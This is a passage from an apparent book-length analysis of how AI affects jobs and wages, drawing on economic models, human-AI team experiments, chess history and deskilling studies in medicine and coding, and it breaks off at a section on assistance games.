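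New tasks do not always make up for the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced US demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, and new tasks added back 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017 the annual loss grew to 0.7 per cent and the gain shrank to 0.35 per cent. They inferred these changes from workers' share of income in each industry, adjusted for the prices of labour and capital, rather than counting tasks directly. They also assumed competitive markets, so a decline in unions' bargaining power would look like automation in their figures. The exact numbers are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

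### Ten hours of work

The size of the productivity effect depends a good deal on how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper. Suppose a product takes ten hours of labour, AI takes over six of them at no cost, and the price falls in proportion to the labour cost, to 40 per cent of what it was. Each unit now needs four hours of labour, so employment falls by 60 per cent unless sales rise.

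The *price elasticity of demand*, e, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e stays constant, sales grow by a factor of 0.4^(−e). Employment is hours per unit times units sold, so it changes by a factor of 0.4 × 0.4^(−e) = 0.4^(1−e). The table gives the results, along with those for AI that takes over nine hours or all ten.

| Elasticity (e) | Sales when AI takes six hours | Employment when AI takes six hours | Employment when AI takes nine hours | Employment when AI takes all ten |
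|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 times | 0.63 times | 0.32 times | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 times | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.95 times | 1.58 times | 3.16 times | 0 |

Tax returns probably belong in the top row, since people won't file more of them just because they become cheaper. Software may belong in the bottom row. Noahpinion quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who expects cheaper code to lead businesses to use far more of it and then need more people to keep it secure. He also expects more lawyers, because AI will help people write more complicated legal documents. Noah Smith thinks Levie is probably right for now.

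When demand is elastic, employment keeps rising as AI takes over more of the hours, until the last column, where AI does all the work. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment would reach ten times its original level if people did only six minutes of the ten hours. Once AI takes over those six minutes too, nobody has a job making the product, however much of it customers buy. No real market would behave this neatly, because demand runs out eventually and AI isn't free, but the example shows that growing employment in a trade is poor evidence that the trade is safe.

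### Five kinds of technology

The example is only about hours, but workers also care about their hourly pay, and that depends on which six hours of work AI takes over. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that expertise earns a good wage only if the work requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days.

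Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to supply the storytelling skill that studios paid them for. Both technologies automate part of a writer's work, but only AI could reduce the value of the writer's expertise.

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories and consider only one pro-worker without reservation. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

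| Category | What it does | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper instead of a manual one | Up or down |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes existing machines better or cheaper | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down |
| Automating | Gives workers' tasks to machines | A robot that installs cables | Down |
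| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician do what once took several specialists | Up for newcomers, often down for the experts |
| New task-creating | Requires work that nobody did before | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Up |

Even a better hand tool can raise or lower the value of its user's work. If electricians can wire twice as many buildings in a week but customers don't want twice as much wiring, the price of wiring may fall so far that electricians earn less. New tasks avoid this problem because they increase the demand for expertise along with the output. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs don't necessarily pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and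 delivery, and they paid poorly because the skills they needed were common or easy to learn.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the categories with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a licensed trade with median pay of $79,000 in the US. The *Aviation Maintenance Automator* monitors the work through a camera on the worker's hard hat and gives instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow. The *AMT Assistant* suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, does the paperwork, and generates practice cases to help juniors learn faster. *AMT Liftoff* helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any experienced technicians.

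The Automator still requires a person's hands, so it preserves human participation for now. But it destroys the value of that participation, because an airline has no reason to pay a mechanic's wage for skills it no longer needs. The Assistant makes mechanics more capable, but it also lets novices compete for work that used to go to senior colleagues. Only Liftoff is unambiguously pro-worker under the definition, because it prepares people for work that almost nobody is doing yet. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that this may make it a rare kind of technology.

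### Expertise and scarcity

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. It requires a technology to expand what workers can do and also to make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so the more people a tool enables to do a job, the less each of them can charge. Gans is particularly annoyed by the treatment of expertise-levelling technologies, because education is one of them and he teaches for a living. Literate people did very well when few others could read, until mass schooling ended their advantage. Gans can't recall anyone calling mass schooling bad for workers.

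He is right that the definition favours whoever already has the skill. Acemoglu and colleagues don't deny this, and they describe the effects of levelling as mixed rather than bad. Their answer to the paradox has to be that demand can grow faster than supply. This has happened with data scientists, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the US had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. But demand outpaces supply only until enough people have trained. Acemoglu and colleagues foresee a *Liftoff II* that would bring new competition for the spacecraft technicians trained by the original tool, and say that this worries them less. So even their one unambiguous category raises the value of a skill only temporarily, possibly for less than a career.

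The comparison with literacy is also incomplete, because someone who learns to read keeps the ability, can take it to any employer and can use it to learn other things. A worker who follows the Automator's instructions has none of its knowledge after taking off the hard hat. Education and software may lower an expert's premium by the same amount, but education leaves newcomers with a skill they can sell.

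Gans also objects that nobody can tell in advance which category a tool will fall into. An AI teaching aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, as Acemoglu and colleagues hope, or it might let less qualified people teach. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to promote pro-worker AI, and Gans would rather economists started by looking for market failures. The uncertainty is less of a problem when the framework is used to explain what a tool has already done to a trade.

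Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) had already gone further in *The Turing Transformation*, rejecting the distinction between automation and augmentation as a guide to who benefits. They use the title phrase for cases in which automation raises the value of many workers' skills and widens the pool of people who can do the remaining tasks. They summarise the idea as "One worker’s automation is another’s augmentation" in an article for the Rotman School of Management.

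The Brookings edition opens with Almon Strowager, a 19th-century American undertaker who allegedly believed that the local telephone operator was redirecting his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. He and members of his family invented a switch that connected calls automatically. The switch improved the telephone for businesses like his, but it also began to eliminate the job of operator, which once employed over 200,000 Americans.

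Ride-hailing apps divided workers in the same way. They automated taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, and augmented people who had a car and a phone but lacked that knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to everyone else's. The newcomers now greatly outnumber the drivers they competed with, so a policy that protected those drivers would have shut out far more people than it helped.

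Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the distribution of gains and losses depends more on whose tasks machines take over than on automation itself. Their argument fits the taxi trade up to 2018, because somebody still had to drive. But automating one worker's task augments another worker only if the other still has a task to do, and drivers lose theirs when cars drive themselves, as they now do in several American cities.

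### When machines can do every task

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a tool letting anyone do anything, without training or judgement, would make all labour cheap. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines this extreme case. It defines AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, a stricter standard than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter.

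One economic model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. Wages then depend on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Workers who lose a task crowd into the tasks that are left, which pushes pay down. But firms also accumulate machines for the automated tasks, and the more machines they have, the more they need people for whatever the machines can't do, which pushes pay up.

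If human tasks have no maximum difficulty, wages can keep rising indefinitely as machines take over more of them. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" simulation, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it. With their values, faster automation speeds up wage growth until machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth then slows and stops at 18 per cent. Above that rate wages collapse, even though some work always remains for people. These figures come from an illustrative economy that can grow by 18 per cent a year, so they do not show how fast a real economy could automate before wages stopped growing.

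If there is a limit to how difficult a task people can do, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much the economy saves and invests. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation causes a collapse, but difficult tasks remain for people, and wages recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up. In each collapse, a person's work comes to earn no more than the capital that could do it instead. Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall simply because automation moves too fast, even if machines never take over every task.

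New tasks save workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but Korinek and Suh think they would not help here. They divide work into units much smaller than the tasks in a job description, such as recalling a fact or recognising an expression on a student's face. On this view, new jobs only recombine old units. Writing prompts for an AI system was a new job, but it involved deciding what to ask for, typing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people already did. A machine that could do every unit could therefore do every new job as soon as the job appeared.

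Much of the disagreement about jobs and AGI is over whether people will keep an advantage in new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that people have this advantage, and for most of industrial history they did, because machines could do only what engineers had designed them to do. A machine that could do whatever people can would not be limited in this way, and for that case Korinek and Suh's assumption seems better. Without such a machine, the historical pattern could continue for a long time.

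### Something to do, but at what wage?

Even if machines could do all the work people do, comparative advantage would still give people something to do. But, as with the lawyer who interviewed witnesses, the price of the machines would limit what people could charge for their work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows how the same limit could apply to a whole economy.

He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work*, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

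To keep growing, the economy has to use machines in all of the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If people specialised in some of that work and left the rest to machines, growth would stall, because the supply of human labour is fixed and what people produced would stop increasing while machine output kept rising. Restrepo compares this to trade in two goods between a small country and a very large one, in which the large country produces both goods and its costs set their prices.

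A worker's maximum wage is then the cost of the computing needed to do their work. Suppose a machine needs $3 worth of computing to do an hour of bookkeeping and $20 worth to spend an hour calming angry customers. Comparative advantage means that someone who can do both should deal with the customers, but the machine's cost still caps their pay at $20 an hour.

The wage ceiling also applies to supplementary work that no machine does. If a potter's wage rose above the cost of the computing that could do the same work, a firm would automate the job. People still do this work because so many are available for it that their pay stays below the cost of automating it.

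As computing power grows and human labour does not, workers' share of total income falls towards zero. If income from computing equals what people earn today, each makes up half the total. If income from computing then grows a thousandfold while wages stay the same, workers' share falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as before it, though particular workers may still lose badly. He imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they could produce things as they did before and earn their old wages. If they earned less in the AGI economy, moving them would increase total output, which can't happen if competitive markets already maximize it.

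This argument has weaknesses, some of which Restrepo acknowledges. It compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation. In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain from the move from partial to full automation. They add that extreme inequality could give the owners of AI enough political power to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute.

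The zone without AGI would also have to outbid the AGI economy for land, energy and minerals. Smith makes the same point about comparative advantage, which helps people less as data centres compete with them for land, food and energy. Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply to their business-as-usual scenario, in which wages had otherwise risen for ever. When the resource took 10 per cent of income, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour lost its scarcity value after 25 years, even though machines never took over every task.

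Research could have the opposite effect. If AI also speeds up technological progress, the same computing power produces more each year, and human work that can substitute for it becomes more valuable too. Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover from a collapse this way. They think faster research and scarce resources will both matter, but they don't model the two together. Starvation wages are therefore possible despite comparative advantage, but the economics doesn't show that they are inevitable.

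### Whether computing power will stay scarce

Zuckerberg argues in the second Meta letter that scarce computing power will go to inventions rather than to replacing workers, and Restrepo partly agrees. He claims that most human work may never be important enough to automate, because computing power could instead go to problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids (Fortune, 2026).

But in Restrepo's model, scarce computing protects the job more than the wage. A potter keeps the work only while the potter is cheaper than a machine. It does support Meta's position that strong demand for inventions would push up the price of computing, and with it the ceiling on wages. If the computing that could replace a bookkeeper cost $30 an hour instead of $3, the bookkeeper could charge ten times as much.

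For this to last, computing has to stay expensive. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, which will attract investment until computing power earns no more than other capital, though they say this may take a long time. Meta is one of the investors, and it also promises free versions of superintelligence to billions of people. If superintelligence is cheap enough to give away, it would probably also be cheap enough to do a bookkeeper's job.

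The computing a task needs can also fall. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms improved the training of language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. If the computing needed to do a person's work fell at a similar rate, the savings would far outweigh a tenfold rise in the price of computing.

There are still good reasons to expect a long transition. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the machines, although many jobs need only a small part of what a brain can do. Thompson and colleagues note that improvements in the price and performance of ordinary processors slowed from 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004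 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. They cite a 2024 analysis which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at much of the work computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automating that work halved every year.

Scarce computing power would also make the transition gentler. Restrepo finds that wages then change gradually, because firms automate a task only when they have accumulated enough capacity to make it worthwhile. When computing power is plentiful and the algorithms' ability is the limit, a single advance can suddenly cut a profession's pay. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore a good one for the coming years or decades, but it doesn't support his conclusion that there will always be plenty of well-paid work.

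### Paying for the human element

Alex Imas has a different reason for optimism. In the post that Noahpinion quotes, he predicts that the jobs that last will be in a "relational sector", where "the human element is the product itself", including nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs and live performers. If customers want a person, a machine that does the same work is a different product, and its price doesn't limit what the person can earn.

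Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine computing power replacing athletes, because the human struggle gives sport its value. But an injured athlete mostly wants to recover and cares less about who treats the injury. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He suspects that a large enough advantage in quality would make up for the missing human in most work, including therapy. His argument is strong for medicine, where patients want a result, but weak for a concert or a football match, where people come for the performance. Many of the jobs on Imas's list, such as teaching and nursing, are somewhere in between.

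A small relational sector could support a lot of people in a rich enough economy. Workers in the US receive a little over half of national income. If AI made the economy ten times larger and people spent 5 per cent of their income on services from other humans, those services would be worth half of today's economy, or about what all workers earn now. However, nearly everyone can supply a human presence, and displaced workers from other trades would want this work. The best musicians might become very rich while most people in the sector earned as little as crossing guards. On Restrepo's account, most of the customers' income would come from owning computing power.

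The 5 per cent is also uncertain. Smith has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid a human driver, and he suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors and companions will care less about the human touch.

Society could reserve some jobs for people regardless of what individual customers prefer. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. If a government held back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

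They also see two ways such jobs could disappear. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting human judges decide people's freedom. And a robot priest might become so convincing, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes, that nobody could tell it from a person. Imas's list of emerging jobs includes "provenance certifiers". If machines could pass for people, the relational sector would need someone to verify that a person had done the work.

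## When a person with a machine does better than the machine alone

Some customers will pay for a human singer, but most employers pay for a result. Once a machine can produce that result by itself, they have a commercial reason to keep a person on the job only if the person improves it. A *team gain* occurs when a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. Augmentation, in which the person does better with the machine than without it, is easier to achieve. A beginner who copies a chess program's moves will play far better than before, but the program would have played just as well without the beginner.

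### When review helps

In the simplest kind of team, a machine proposes an answer and a person checks it. Suppose the machine is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, and spoils a share f of its correct answers by changing them to wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The machine alone is right with probability a. Review therefore helps only if the errors it corrects, (1 − a)c, outnumber the correct answers it spoils, af. Rearranging this gives a threshold for the machine's accuracy:

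a < c / (c + f)

A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of a machine's errors but makes 10 per cent of its correct answers wrong will improve the results only if the machine's accuracy is below 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 answers | Correct answers spoilt per 100 answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 7 | +5 points |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | none |
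| 90% | 4 | 9 | −5 points |
| 95% | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the first and last rows. Only the machine has improved, so the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. The lawyer who read her assistant's drafts stopped being useful for the same reason, even though she was still as good at law as before.

Review can still help when the machine's accuracy is above the threshold, if the machine flags its low-confidence answers. Suppose a machine with 95 per cent accuracy flags ten of every 100 answers, and those ten include four of its five errors. Its accuracy on the flagged answers is only 60 per cent, well below the threshold. The same reviewer, reading only those ten, corrects 1.6 errors on average and spoils 0.6 correct answers. Review now raises overall accuracy by one percentage point, whereas reviewing all 100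 answers would lower it by 7.5, and the reviewer has a tenth as much to read. The fifth error goes unreviewed because the machine gave that answer with high confidence.

A reviewer can also learn when to leave an answer alone, which lowers f. To improve on a machine that is 95 per cent accurate, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of its errors must spoil less than about 2 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine is 99 per cent accurate, the limit is about 0.4 per cent. Even if this reviewer spoiled none, they would then add only 0.4 percentage points, so an employer would be paying someone to read 250 answers for each one they corrected. Suleyman's accountant, who has to check 100 tax returns because one of them is wrong, is in roughly this position.

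Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much harm the mistakes do. A missed tumour, for example, is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. If each error the reviewer removes would have done ten times as much harm as each one the reviewer introduces, review reduces the total harm as long as a is below 10c/(10c + f). For the reviewer in the table, that raises the threshold from 80 to about 98 per cent.

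### What experiments with teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

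The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone beat people, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments in the sample, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was below the AI's own score.

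The people sorting birds must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent. Those reading hotel reviews spoilt more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, c and f both get worse as a task moves beyond the reviewer's ability, so the threshold falls as the machine's lead over the reviewer grows.

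The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above it. That gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can fill in, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked one. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

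Showing people the AI's confidence made no detectable difference, and neither did showing them explanations. This is weaker evidence against flagging than it seems, because flagging sends reviewers only the doubtful answers, so they can't make the confident ones worse, as they can when they see every answer with a confidence score.

All of these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the averages describe older systems. The averages also leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine could do alone, where teams might be most useful. The pattern will probably last longer than the averages. That is discouraging for reviewers, because as machines improve, more tasks will fall into the group where adding a person made things worse. The difficult diagnoses on which Microsoft's system far outscored doctors would already be in that group.

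More recent work in medicine has had mixed results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 bowel examinations by 13 Norwegian doctors. The AI system marked possible polyps (growths in the lining of the bowel) on the doctor's screen. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the system and 39.5 per cent while they used it. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

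Pedersen and colleagues could not have tested the system on its own, because somebody has to steer the instrument and remove what it finds. The team therefore needs the doctor for a reason unrelated to judgement, and will until a machine can steer the instrument.

In a coding experiment published in January 2026, people working with an AI assistant mostly added time to what it could do alone. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software developers did two short programming tasks, half of them with an assistant based on GPT-4o, already an old model by then. The assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Average completion times for the two groups were about 23 and 25 minutes, too close to count as a real difference,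 because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The four who handed the work over to it were the fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes.

### Chess, from partner to spectator

Chess has the longest record of how teams of people and machines fare as the machines improve. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 computers at once and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he wrote that contests between people and computers had been interesting for only about ten years, because the machines "quickly went from too weak to too strong".

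During those years he tried playing with a machine instead of against one. In "Advanced Chess", which he introduced at León in Spain in 1998, each player could consult a computer during the game. He had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers prevented tactical blunders and left more time for strategy, and Kasparov felt that human creativity mattered even more than usual. But the computers also removed his advantage in calculation. Six games are weak evidence, though the result fits what Acemoglu and colleagues say about expertise-levelling tools.

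In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a machine built for chess, failed to reach the last eight. With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) announced that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had beaten the grandmasters using three computers. Their ratings, 1685 and 1398, were those of ordinary club players.

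Kasparov attributed their victory to "better process". They were skilled at getting the computers to look very deeply into particular positions, which let them use what they knew about the computers without relying much on what they knew about chess. If they had overruled the machines, they would probably have spoilt a lot of good moves. They won eight years after a computer had beaten the world champion, so people can be much worse than a machine at a whole task and still contribute to it. The result suggests that some of the losing teams in the 106 experiments were badly organised, though one tournament doesn't overturn the average of those experiments.

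The opportunity seems to have shrunk since then. According to The Spectator, players in correspondence chess, who may think about a move for days or weeks, are now free to use computers. Before computers were strong, the best correspondence players won by wide margins. Hans Berliner took the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. By the 32nd championship, only the player in last place won or lost more than two games, according to a US Chess forum contributor in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. The contributor checked a couple of that player's defeats with a chess program and found that the final positions were even, so his moves may not have been why he lost those games.

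The people may have contributed something despite all those draws. If good play by both sides ends in a draw, a player could improve on the program's moves without ever changing a result. But an employer who pays for results would gain nothing from such an improvement.

Unlike other work, chess has fixed rules, two players with the same aim, and nothing hidden on the board. Kasparov contrasts it with poker, in which players have to allow for cards they cannot see. But he noted in 2010 that poker programs were already improving against strong players, so hidden information alone does not help people. They have an advantage only when they have relevant information that the machine lacks. For example, a family lawyer may know that her client would rather lose money than face his brother in court, a fact that no legal database contains.

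The chess record is therefore a poor guide to decisions such as whether a client should sue. It is more useful for the parts of a job that resemble chess, such as reading a scan or checking a calculation, where people agree on the aim and the machine has all the evidence.

### Losing the skill that review needs

Reviewers learn through practice to correct errors without spoiling good answers, and they lose that practice when a machine does the work. Suppose the share of errors they correct (c) then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the share of good answers they spoil (f) rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The threshold, the machine accuracy above which review does more harm than good, falls from 80 to about 67 per cent, while the machine's accuracy is presumably still rising.

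Using machines can strengthen people's own skills. Bobby Fischer set the record for the youngest chess grandmaster in 1958. It lasted until 1991, but players had broken it about 20 more times by 2010. Kasparov credits game databases for much of this, and notes that strong programs gave children a top-level opponent at home. These players still had to compete without help, so they used the machines to get more practice. At work, by contrast, people often have a machine do the tasks that would have kept them in practice.

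The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed all of these examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

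Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The drop of six points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so something else may explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI.

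If the decline is real, it may also explain part of the tool's apparent benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may arise because exposure to AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. A six-point fall would account for most of the eight-point gap. Zhou thinks the idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

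The Norwegian doctors did no worse after they stopped using the system. In the third phase of the trial, the less experienced group found polyps in 36.3 per cent of examinations, up from 31.9 per cent at the start, and the experienced group in 27.2 per cent, down from 28.3. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the system, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small effect, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

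The Norwegian result is more relevant to a hospital that might have to switch its system off, and it is reassuring. The Polish doctors' situation was closer to that of reviewers, who have to notice what the machine misses while still working with it every day.

The doctors in Poland may have lost a skill they already had, but a junior who works with AI may never acquire the skill they need. Shen and Tamkin designed their coding experiment to test this. The tasks used Trio, a programming library that none of the developers had used before, and afterwards everyone took a quiz on it without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The developers without the assistant had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix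 them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
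| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The main comparison is stronger because Shen and Tamkin chose at random who got the assistant. But the quiz came right after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible for a flat fee. Developers who expect to maintain the code for years have more reason to understand it. However, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which do the work without requiring anyone to think about what to ask.

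Larger trials in education found both losses and gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. An employer could also leave the practice to the person, but would have to accept slower work today to get better reviewers later, and competitors who skipped the practice would be cheaper in the meantime.

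### Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a machine is so accurate that no reviewer can improve its answers, there may still be good reasons to involve a person, including accountability. A client can sue a lawyer and a regulator can take away her licence, whereas software has no licence to lose. The software's vendor could accept liability instead, and for many purposes a wealthy vendor would be a better defendant. A licensed individual adds something only if she has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse a bad draft. Her clients have someone to blame but are no safer if she signs 300 drafts a day without reading them.

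Accountability can protect only a limited number of jobs, because one partner can answer for the work of a whole firm, as partners already do for the juniors they supervise. A rule that someone must be responsible for every contract does not require a separate lawyer for each one.

Legitimacy is a stronger reason, but it applies in fewer cases. A tenant who loses her home in court may accept the decision because a judge with lawful authority heard her side and gave reasons. A program that predicted such rulings perfectly would not have that authority, just as a pollster who correctly predicts an election cannot appoint the government. The same reasoning applies to jurors, legislators and perhaps the people who decide whom to fire. It does not apply to most paid work, since nobody needs public authority to draft a lease or write software.

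The remaining reason is that a person may have information that the machine lacks. A surgical program might predict the results of a knee operation better than any surgeon, but whether to operate also depends on how much the patient minds the pain and what she would give up to go on gardening. Machines will get some of this information as people give their assistants access to messages and medical records, but no record could contain preferences that the patient forms only when she thinks about the choice.

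The patient's knowledge is a good reason for her to make the decision, however capable the program becomes. It is a much weaker reason to keep the surgeon involved. The patient needs somebody to explain the options and take her answer seriously. If the program can do that as well as the surgeon can, the surgeon's part in the decision depends on whether the patient wants to talk to a human.

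## Training and testing AI to work with people

The patient deciding about her knee knows what she wants, but the surgical program lacks that information. The best-known mathematical model of a helpful machine, the *assistance game*, starts from the same situation. A person and a machine both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is.

### A shared reward and a hidden goal

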